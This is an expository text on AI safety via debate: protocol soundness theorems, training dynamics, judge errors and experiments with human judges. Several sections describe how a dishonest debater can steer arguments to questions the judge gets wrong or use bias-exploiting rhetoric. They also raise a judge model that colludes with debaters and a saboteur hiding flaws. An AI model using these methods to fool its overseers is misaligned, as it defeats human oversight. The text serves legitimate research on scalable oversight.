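A debate protocol includes an honest strategy for each debater. The protocol is complete if an honest Alice usually wins when her claim is true, whatever Bob does, and sound if an honest Bob usually wins when her claim is false, whatever Alice does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets "usually" mean any fixed probability above one half, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can bring that probability arbitrarily close to one.

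Neither condition implies that a debater will choose to be honest. That depends on the incentives, which are stronger in some protocols than in others. A strategy is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a weaker notion, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other (the follower) will see it and pick the best reply. In rock, paper, scissors, the follower always wins but has no dominant strategy, because the winning move depends on the leader's. Bob can learn honesty once if it is dominant, but if it is only a best reply, he may have to learn a new version of it whenever Alice changes the way she argues.

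### Challenging one step of a written argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their protocol, doubly-efficient debate, with the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and whether it is right is a matter of human judgement. But having experts read every contract the system writes during training would be far too expensive. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less.

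The theory represents the task as a list of instructions that takes T steps to carry out. Some steps require human judgement, and the theory represents the human as an oracle, a black box that answers small questions. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training. Only the judge questions real people, so the amount of human time needed depends only on how many questions the judge asks.

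If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the debate could work like the one about a circuit. Alice would write out all T steps, and the judge would check one that Bob disputes. Bob would only have to predict what a human would say about each step, so he could win even if Alice had unlimited computing power.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to collect the studies, discard any with a clear methodological flaw and analyse the rest. In practice people disagree about whether a particular study is clearly flawed, so each such step works as follows.

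1. Alice states the probability that a human would call the study flawed, say 3/4.
2. Fresh copies of Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is at most 3/4, Alice discards the study. Otherwise she keeps it.
4. Bob either lets the step stand or stops the debate.
5. If he stops it, the judge puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

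If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it.

The draw in the second step is fair as long as one of the two copies picks its number at random, because neither can see the other's number. Without this draw, Alice could report accurate probabilities and still discard exactly the studies that hurt her case, and no single step would look wrong.

Alice might also cheat by a small amount at many steps. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if reviewers approve all 100 of its parts. If each part has a 99 per cent chance of approval, the whole plan has only a 37 per cent chance. Alice can make the plan look certain to pass by reporting 100 per cent for each part, though each figure is off by only one percentage point. The theorem therefore covers only calculations that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which means that if no human answer changes in probability by more than δ, the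 probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. In this example, K is about 100.

Under this condition, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and about 130 repetitions raise this to 99 per cent. The number of questions the judge asks grows with K² but does not depend on T, so the argument can be very long. Even for K = 1, however, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. For a calculation of a million steps, the protocol saves work only if K is well below 1,000.

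Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write everything out. This excludes any conclusion for which she cannot produce an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems may reach conclusions that have no such argument of manageable length. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately. After training, the developers would still run the debate but would not consult people. They would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected, so the only evidence users would have for it is that he did not object.

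### Why the human is a black box

Shamir's method needs only one prover, but theorists insist on two debaters because of what the method requires of the verifier. It turns the calculation into algebra, and the verifier then has to ask about values that correspond to no real input. That is possible for a computer program whose code is known, but a person who can say whether one study or another is flawed has no answer for a point in the algebra that lies between the two.

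Complexity theorists showed in the 1990s that Shamir's theorem fails if the calculation may consult an arbitrary black box. The PCP theorem, which lets a verifier test a suitably encoded proof by reading three randomly chosen bits, fails under the same condition. A result relativises if it holds whatever black box one adds. Irving and colleagues' theorem about debate relativises, which is the main theoretical reason for having a second debater.

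Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask how much an AI system can prove on its own. They point out that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every calculation that queries a black box. If the result depends on each of many unpredictable answers from the box, the verifier has to check them all.

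Chen, Kalai and Xi's methods work if the calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers change. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. Against a prover of limited computing power, the verifier needs to ask on the order of 1/ε questions, or roughly a hundred if the result can survive errors in 1 per cent of the answers. The researchers think robustness is a natural requirement where people make mistakes anyway, and suggest achieving it by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Another of their methods needs only one question, but it requires the black box to be a simple polynomial. A database can be converted into one, but nobody knows how to do this with a person.

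If a calculation is robust, the judge no longer has to wonder whether Bob is skilled or trying hard. But this method requires specifying the whole procedure in advance, whereas debaters can decide how to break up a question as they go.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their 2025 protocol, prover–estimator debate, for arguments too long to write out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, without having to say which is false. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

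1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives it a probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims, and an agreed rule determines how their truth settles the claim.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination, and the agreed rule turns it into a result for the claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, Bob gains and she loses.
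5. Alice picks a sub-claim, Bob's probability for it carries over, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. At the leaf, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

Alice also gets a small starting reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level, so they are highest at the leaf.

Consider again the false claim that Alice defends with 100 steps, exactly one of them wrong. Bob can now say that the claim is false because one step is wrong, and that it is equally likely to be any of the 100. His figures are consistent, even though he gives each step a probability of 99 per cent and the conclusion a probability of zero. Suppose Alice picks a step at random and says that 99 per cent is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is right and loses 0.99 if it is wrong, and on average

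0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

To profit, she would have to know something about where the flaw is. Under the earlier rules, Bob lost because neither of them knew. Now Alice does. (A real debate would split the argument into only a few parts at a time. With q parts there are 2^q combinations, and the bound on Bob's work grows like 2^(3q).)

But a dishonest Bob can give the same figures when all 100 steps are right. Alice then knows that 99 per cent is too low for every step, but she can gain only 0.01 by saying so. With a single split and rewards set for ρ = 4, she could have collected a starting reward of 1/16 if Bob had been honest, but his lie leaves her with 1/100.

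To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the split to be ρ-stable. If each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, however the errors coincide. An argument that needs all 100 steps has a ρ of 100. A claim that rests on a majority of studies, two thirds of which support it, has a ρ of 4. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. The version of July 2026 corrects this.)

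So an honest Alice needs arguments with some redundancy. For instance, if she has written a computer program, she should supply enough overlapping tests that the program is probably correct even if Bob doubts each one. The protocol rejects a true claim if every argument she has for it is unstable. It cannot accept such claims without also accepting obfuscated arguments for false ones, because the debaters may behave identically in both cases.

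If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her splits are stable, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels, however Bob plays. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with a moderate multiple of her computing power can limit her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, so she does best by answering correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. With ε = 0.01, that is 95 per cent. But the conditions are demanding. For ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice can lack stable splits on at most about one question in 25,600, and at most the same share can involve sub-claims she can't answer.

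The guarantee is an average because of how the proof constructs Bob. The proof starts with equal probabilities for every combination and corrects them wherever Alice could tell Bob's figures from the truth. Nobody could make these corrections in practice, since they require the true answers, but the proof shows that a Bob of limited size exists. He is like a weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and is right about 70 per cent of those days, but who can still be badly wrong about a particular day. Similarly, the judge learns that Alice is right about most questions, but this is weaker evidence about the question at hand.

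The transcript now contains probabilities, as in the conversations between Ann and Ben, but they may not be what Bob believes. He does well by stating any probabilities that Alice cannot exploit, and which ones she can exploit depends on what she knows. So even a judge who knew that Bob was playing perfectly could not infer his posterior from the transcript.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

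Li and colleagues presented a protocol whose guarantee holds for every question. It covers the same class of problems as the work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who had suspected that an average guarantee was the best possible. The protocol also makes honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters.

Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob then checks how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. This repeats until they reach a sub-claim that is not split further, which the judge checks.

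In the earlier example, the judge will accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Suppose the protocol allows a sensitivity of up to 4.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Papers she must be wrong about if the claim is false | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | at least 50 | 1.98 | Bob picks a paper |
| 66 | at least 17 | 3.88 | Bob picks a paper |
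| 60 | at least 11 | 5.45 | Alice loses |
| 50 | at least 1 | 50 | Alice loses |

Here, the sensitivity is the first column divided by the second. If the claim is false, Bob's chance of picking a paper she is wrong about is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity, so limiting the sensitivity to 4 keeps that chance at 1/4 or more.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were wrong. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, and looks for the weights that

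minimise t₁ + … + t_q, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the sub-claims in each block.

The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight, and Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she is wrong about form a block. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17. The sensitivity defined this way is the same as the ρ of prover–estimator debate.

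If the debate has d levels, Bob has to pick a false sub-claim d times in a row, which he does with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, he catches a lie in a single debate with probability at least 1/64. Alice's chance of defending a false claim through 300 debates without being caught is then at most (63/64)³⁰⁰, or just under 1 per cent. If every claim splits into 99 parts, a complete check would cover 99³ leaves, nearly a million. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge would have to check only one of these, but Alice would have to write them all out and Bob would have to go through them.

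Bob needs to understand only how the sub-claims fit together, not which ones are false, so an obfuscated argument gives Alice no advantage. As before, some true claims fail. If 60 of the 99 papers support the claim, it is true, but Alice can't defend it with an honest count. If she says 66, she leaves at least six false sub-claims for Bob to find in repeated debates. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has a sensitivity of 100, and it also fails unless Alice can find another way to split it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs separately.

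Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the leaves are all different questions, and Bob and the judge together consult the human-judgment oracle m times. Then there are two possible oracles such that the claim is true under one and false under the other, and Bob and the judge can tell them apart with an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 99 per cent of the time under both, they need at least 0.98ρᵈ consultations, or 63 in the example. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument.

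The proof uses a set of leaves that would reverse the conclusion but that Bob and the judge are unlikely to look at. The two oracles differ only on these leaves. If Alice argues the same way with both oracles, Bob and the judge see no difference until they happen to look at one of these leaves.

The count includes Bob's own predictions of human answers, so the bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, even though the judge makes only one check. To beat the bound, theorists would have to stop treating human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues doubt that the classical methods for doing so could work, because they would require reading human judgement like a program's code.

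### Whether training finds the honest strategy

These theorems all show that a good strategy exists, but training still has to find it among the vast number of things a debater could write. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) treat training as a repeated game in which each debater chooses from finitely many statements. A debater's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by making the single best statement in every round. If both debaters keep their average regret low, their average play across all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

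A debater needs to do more than find the exact best reply to everything its opponent has done so far. In the worst case, an efficient method that relies on such replies has regret of the order of √N, which for 1,000-bit statements is a number with about 150 digits. But if the debater adds random noise to the rewards before choosing its reply, the regret over T rounds is only of the order of √(T ln N). Ignoring constant factors, about 70,000 rounds would then bring the average regret for these statements down to 0.1.

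This result assumes that a debater can search all N statements for the best one in a single step, which real training can only approximate. It also applies only to the average over all rounds, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the last version of the debaters, which developers would normally keep.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied the further difficulty that debaters start out not knowing what will convince the judge. Each round of their model has a question and a verdict, but the debaters never see the correct answer.

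One of their examples has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. With the strong argument, Alice wins if and only if her answer is right. With the weak one, the verdict depends entirely on Bob's reply. Alice starts with a random answer and a random argument, and keeps them until she loses. If Bob tries to minimise his worst-case losses, conceding every round is as good as any other strategy, because in the worst case Alice has the right answer and the strong argument and wins every round whatever he does. But there is a 1/4 chance that Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and if Bob always concedes, she never has to change them. On average, she is therefore wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds.

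Lechner and colleagues recommend training Bob to minimise his regret instead, so that he doesn't count rounds he could not have won. He then objects whenever an objection can succeed, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play.

Even that doesn't always work. In another example, debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can get half of all questions wrong, while two debaters who cooperate to find out what the judge accepts make at most one mistake. Cooperation could therefore be a better way to learn, but it requires both systems to try to give correct answers. Irving and colleagues proposed debate because developers can't assume they will.

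A single wrong verdict can mislead the debaters on many later questions, because they cannot compare it with the correct answer. On some problems, cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of k times d mistakes when the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers afterwards, the number of mistakes would grow only roughly in line with k.

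The three protocols also differ in how hard they are to train. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy. For prover–estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. They say developers can then tell from Alice's average reward whether training has succeeded. That works only if Bob is close to his best reply, because Alice can also earn a high reward by lying to a weak opponent.

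### What the judge can conclude from one leaf

After a debate under Li and colleagues' rules, the judge has checked one leaf and may understand nothing else in the argument. What makes the leaf informative is a guarantee about how Bob picked it. A judge who starts with even odds on the claim should be barely more confident after Alice survives one debate, at 50.4 per cent. After she survives 300, the figure is 99 per cent. (A defeat tells the judge less, because the claim may be true but have no sufficiently robust argument.)

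In the sum game, this calculation depended on Bob's skill and motive, which the others could not see. Here, a computer program could find the weights and make the random draws in public, as with the verifier's coin tosses in an interactive proof. Alice, Bob and the judge could then calculate the same bound and know that the others could too.

Such evidence can overcome private doubts if there are enough debates. Suppose Bob's own information leaves him 1 per cent sure of the claim. If he knows that an honest Alice would always survive, he should be 53 per cent sure after she survives 300 debates and 99 per cent sure after 600. If everyone can rule out doubts stronger than Bob's, 600 debates bring the three of them close to a common 0.99-belief in the claim. This is still not common knowledge, because a lying Alice could have survived all 600 by luck.

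This works only if it is also common knowledge, or nearly so, that the draws were random and that Alice could not foresee them. The parties must also know, in the same way, that the agreed rule connects the sub-claims to the claim. If most published papers on a subject can be wrong in the same way, the judge may become 99 per cent confident that most papers support the claim without learning whether the claim is true. Finally, the parties must be able to rely on the judge's answers at the leaves, which the theorems treat as correct. If Bob thinks the judge can't tell a sound paper from an unsound one, Alice's survival will not change his mind. And if the judge doesn't know what Bob thinks of those answers, the judge can't know whether Bob is convinced.

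Prover–estimator debate needs all this and also common knowledge that Bob's training brought him close to his best reply, which no transcript can establish. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes the developer responsible for showing that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, that the system makes few mistakes there, that its error rate will not drift after deployment, and that the remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. Even if the developer shows all of this and everyone knows it, they have common knowledge only of an error rate, and Bob may still have private reasons to think that the answer in front of them is one of the errors.

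## When the judge is wrong in predictable ways

Every protocol so far ends with the judge answering a small question, and the theorems assume that this answer is right. Real judges make mistakes, and the harm depends largely on whether a debater can predict which questions the judge will get wrong.

### Mistakes nobody can foresee

Suppose the judge gets one leaf in ten wrong, and nothing the debaters do affects which one. A strategy that would win a share w of debates before a perfect judge now wins

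0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w.

This rises with w, so the best strategy does not change. The rewards are noisier and training takes longer, but training still pushes the debaters in the same direction. Repeating the debate also helps. If the honest debater wins each debate with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the majority verdict of 11 debates is right 99.97 per cent of the time.

Random mistakes do more damage when a single failure decides the outcome. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice might have to survive 300 debates in a row. If the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true leaves, her chance of surviving them all is only 5 per cent. If five people answer each leaf independently and the majority decides, her chance rises to 99.7 per cent.

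### Mistakes a debater can aim for

Now suppose that a debate can end at any of 1,000 leaves, and that the judge always accepts a false answer at ten of them. The error rate is only 1 per cent, but the mistakes no longer average out, because the judge makes the same ones every time. A dishonest Alice who knows the judge well wins if she can steer the debate to any one of those ten leaves.

She may not be able to steer every debate to every leaf. The table shows her chance of being able to reach at least one of the ten leaves, assuming they are scattered at random.

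| Leaves Alice can steer the debate to | Chance that the judge is wrong at one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 200 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

This example assumes that the judge starts with even odds on Alice's claim and that Bob exposes every lie that doesn't end at one of the ten leaves. If the judge thinks a lie has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the judge will consider a surviving claim 99 per cent likely to be true. If Alice can in fact steer the debate to any of 100 leaves, the correct probability is about 60 per cent.

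Bob can play perfectly and still lose if the judge misreads the evidence. In the sum game with the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, suppose the list is badly handwritten and the judge reads the first 1 as a 7. Alice claims a total of 37 instead of 31 and puts the whole error on that number. Bob correctly disputes her false sums of 15, then 10, then 7, but the judge looks up the number, sees a 7 and rules for Alice. A dishonest Bob could also use the misreading to defeat an honest Alice, by leading the judge to the same number.

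Li and colleagues' protocol is harder to exploit, because Bob picks the sub-claims at random. In their example of 99 papers, Alice can safely make the false claim that 66 support her only if the judge is wrong about at least 17 of them, or 17 per cent of all the papers. But that share shrinks as debates get deeper. If each paper's soundness depends on 99 further points under the same rule, and each of those on 99 more, she needs the judge to be wrong at 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 leaves, or about half a per cent. Random mistakes would almost never cover all of these leaves, but a misconception affecting one type of question might.

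Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They think what matters is the judge's worst-case performance across all the claims an adversary could bring about. A judge can do very well on average over typical claims and still do terribly in the worst case. Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise this theoretical argument in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

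A debater can exploit a general weakness in the judge without memorising individual leaves. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models write debates about detective stories and gave one side rhetoric designed to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for long answers or technical language. Among 369 human judges, this rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. The researchers told the models which tricks to use, so the result doesn't show that debaters would discover them in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treats exploiting the judge as the default outcome of debate training with current models and protocols, unless developers restrict the debaters.

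The direction of the judge's mistakes also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 14 of 20 settings with model judges, at least 70 per cent of the errors were endorsements of a wrong answer. Such errors favour a debater who proposes a falsehood over one who objects to it.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to build a protocol that tolerates the judge's mistakes without knowing where they are. It assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that fraction depends on which questions are counted. People may be right about 99 per cent of what others normally ask them, yet trained debaters may ask them almost entirely about the other 1 per cent. Developers can watch the trained debaters to see which questions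 reach the judge, but that doesn't tell them how often people get those questions wrong.

The proposed remedy lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, overrule the judge on some questions. He chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions, and if the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the judge's answer with his own. If ε is 1 per cent and the judge always accepts a false answer to ten of 1,000 equally common questions, Bob could mark those ten, and Alice would gain nothing by steering the debate to them.

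A dishonest Bob has the same right to change answers, so Alice can win only if her argument still holds after he changes the ones he likes least. With unlimited computing power on both sides, she wins exactly when she has an argument that can withstand errors on a fraction ε of questions. An argument that needs every step to be right fails here because Bob can defeat it by changing one answer. Such an argument also fails under Li and colleagues' rules.

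Bob's rule would be too large to write down. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob near the start of the debate, as in cross-examination, and asking it separately whether the rule marks each question. Developers could test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy would have to work out in advance where the judge is likely to go wrong, which could be very hard. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee would hold for debaters of limited power.

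Another problem, which a reader raised, is that the quota applies to all questions, and only a tiny fraction of them may bear on a particular claim. If Bob chooses his rule after seeing the claim, he might be able to mark every answer Alice needs.

In another comment, someone asked how to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One reply was to have larger teams with more expertise and time answer a sample of the questions, which gives some idea of how often ordinary judges err. The other was to set ε slightly below the level at which debate stops being useful for the work at hand. Because that choice doesn't depend on how often the judge errs, the judge might still make more mistakes than the protocol allows for.

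### Five judges instead of one

Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose juries of diverse judges as a partial defence. The arithmetic behind juries is old. If five judges are each right with probability 0.7, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five jurors are right. If all the jurors make the same mistakes, they always vote the same way, and the jury's chance of being right stays at 0.7 however many members it has.

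Most juries would fall somewhere in between, because some questions are hard for nearly everyone. Suppose that each judge is right 90 per cent of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 40 per cent of the time on the rest, so the average is still 70 per cent. A jury of five that decides by majority vote is right 99 per cent of the time on the easier questions. On the harder ones, where most judges are wrong, voting lowers accuracy from 40 to 32 per cent. Overall, the jury is right 72 per cent of the time, barely better than one judge. If a debater can steer every dispute to a hard question, the jury's overall accuracy falls to 32 per cent.

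*SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a jury. If K judges each err with probability ε, and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ on average, the variance of the share of mistaken votes is proportional to

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), five judges cut the variance to a fifth. If ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce it only as much as 1.7 independent judges would, and no number of judges can reduce it more than two independent ones would.

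Diversity among judges helps more against an adversary than these averages suggest. Suppose five judges each have ten bad leaves among the 1,000. If all five have the same ten, Alice still has ten targets. If each judge's ten are scattered independently, the chance that even one leaf would fool three of the five is about 1 per cent. But if three judges share a misconception, Alice has all ten targets again. Judges of different ages and nationalities may therefore offer little protection if they all learned the same mistaken physics.

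Several questions about jury design remain open, including how to weigh jurors' confidence, whether jurors should discuss the case before voting, and whether to combine people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues tested several of these choices and found that majority voting did not correct an error that most judges shared.

Shared mistakes also make it harder to know how much confidence a vote justifies. Starting from even odds, a unanimous vote by five independent judges, each right 70 per cent of the time, should leave everyone 98.6 per cent confident in the verdict. If the five always make the same mistakes, it should leave everyone only 70 per cent confident. So even when the vote is common knowledge, judges and debaters who disagree about how independent the judges were can draw quite different conclusions from it.

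### What a safety case asks of the judge

Developers would need evidence that the judge is good enough before they relied on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats this as one of the most challenging parts of its argument. It assumes that random errors will cancel out during training and asks the developer to limit systematic ones. The judge would be a model trained to imitate human judges, so the developer would have to limit both the people's errors and those the model adds.

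| What the developer must show | Proposed evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges make few systematic errors | trial debates, comparison with known answers in fields such as mathematics, and checks for known biases elsewhere | good results in mathematics may not carry over, people may have unknown biases, and it is unclear how few errors are few enough |
| The model adds few systematic errors | tests showing that it lacks the ability to scheme or deceive | a sufficiently capable judge model may have that ability |

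The main worry is that the model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. If tests cannot rule this out, the sketch relies on the measures it already proposes against scheming by the debaters. It also suggests giving judges better tools, choosing their number and type better, and letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

These checks tell us more about average performance than about the worst case. Trial debates between today's debaters can show how often judges err on the questions those debaters reach, but stronger debaters may reach other questions. The sketch concedes that there is no good way to tell where the judge fails, so it assumes that every remaining error has the worst possible effect. It therefore confines the system to AI research in a sealed data centre, where a few bad actions should not cause a disaster.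 It also leaves out questions involving value judgements, expecting people to be less biased about the rest.

One safeguard is to debate the system's final research paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. If each debate independently has a one in ten chance of missing a flaw, the chance that five debates all miss it is one in 100,000. But if judges systematically overlook that type of flaw, all five will miss it. According to the sketch, a saboteur would therefore need a flaw that debates miss very reliably, and the argument that a saboteur couldn't manage this relies on threat modelling.

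### When a little checking makes things worse

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists limited ability to verify expert work among the main weaknesses of human supervision, alongside biased judgement. Letting the judge check more of what the debaters write may not help, because a judge who can check only a few statements may do worse than one who can check none.

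In an informal experiment posted online, two judge models did worse with a few fact-checks than with none. The debaters had read descriptions of three invented worlds and argued over 106 questions about them, one for the right answer and one for a plausible wrong answer. The judge had not seen the descriptions but could ask another model whether they supported particular assertions. With no checks, the dishonest debater persuaded the stronger judge in 1.9 per cent of debates. This rose to 8.8 per cent with one check and 9.4 per cent with two, then fell to 5.3 per cent with five. With 20 checks, the stronger judge made no mistakes, though this condition covered only 39 debates.

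The transcripts were the same in every condition, so the debaters had not adapted to the checks. The checks did harm because of how the judges chose and interpreted them. Sometimes the judge asked about a broadly true statement by the honest debater and was told "no". In one case the judge asked whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text said that it had paid but did not mention a dispute, so the checker should have answered that the text didn't address the question. In other cases the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of the argument.

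An ideal reasoner would not be worse off on average, since it would weigh each answer properly or ignore it. Suppose Bob makes ten statements, of which nine are true but trivial and one is false and crucial. A judge who checks two at random has a 20 per cent chance of finding the false one. If a sound argument would always pass, and the judge started with even odds, two confirmations should raise the judge's confidence in the argument only from 50 to 56 per cent. A judge who infers from them that Bob is generally reliable may become far more confident than that, and would have been better off without the confirmations.

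The experiment used old Llama models, and a better checker would have prevented some of the mistakes. Stronger judges might avoid the rest, but people also tend to trust someone whose checkable statements turn out to be true. The formal protocols reduce this danger by fixing in advance what each check means, so the judge never has to decide how much a result matters.

### The debaters can read the judge

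To exploit the judge's mistakes, a debater has to predict them. It learns to do this in training, where it sees many verdicts and is rewarded for anticipating the next one. In doubly-efficient debate, even an honest debater needs to predict the judge. Kovařík and Carey propose evaluating a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, since debaters will learn to give that answer. If the judge has predictable weaknesses, the most persuasive answer may depend more on those weaknesses than on the facts.

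There is some evidence that language models adjust their positions to the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), debaters learned about the judge's character, for example that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. They tended to prefer the position that suited the judge over the one that matched their own prior beliefs.

The judge has no comparable insight into the debaters. A debater may argue for a side because it believes that side is right, because it expects the judge to believe so, or because it was assigned that side. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only 30 per cent of the judges could say afterwards which side had used the manipulative rhetoric.

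Ann and Ben could each learn from what the other said, but in a debate the learning may go only one way. Suppose Alice's claim is true and Alice, Bob and the judge all believe it, though Bob argued against it because that was his role. Alice and Bob may both be able to tell that the judge is convinced, but the judge can't tell whether Bob is, so the claim is not common knowledge.

The judge is even worse off in the bad handwriting example. Alice and Bob both know that the total is 31 and that the judge now thinks it is 37. They may even have common knowledge that the judge is mistaken. The judge may take Alice's win as a sign that she also thinks the total is 37.

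Asking the judge to explain the verdict would make this imbalance worse, because the debaters would learn more about the judge while the judge learned nothing about them. The judge does get some information about Bob when Bob overrules him, since Bob can do so only a limited number of times and has reason to do it where he expects the judge to rule against him. But he has that reason whether the judge is about to make a mistake or to catch him in a lie.

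## What experiments with human judges have found

To test debate on people, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judges can't. Michael describes the standard approach, sandwiching, which gives non-experts an AI system's help and tests whether they become as accurate as experts. In most of these experiments, the debaters' only expertise is that they have read a long story the judge hasn't.

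### Debates about a story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reported the earliest of these tests and found no benefit from debate. Hired writers argued for a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Then 194 online workers, who could all open the story, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Some also saw passages the writers had quoted from the story, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

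The writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments, and also allowed judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent, and otherwise abstained. With quotations alone, they were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. Judges therefore did slightly worse with the debate, though the difference could be due to chance.

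*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could not read the story. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judge saw only what they wrote and short quotations that the software had checked against the story, and could continue the debate for as long as seemed useful. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates, compared with 74 per cent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). In a consultancy, a single person argued for an answer that was right half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage: judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 used quotations poorly and was not very good at lying.

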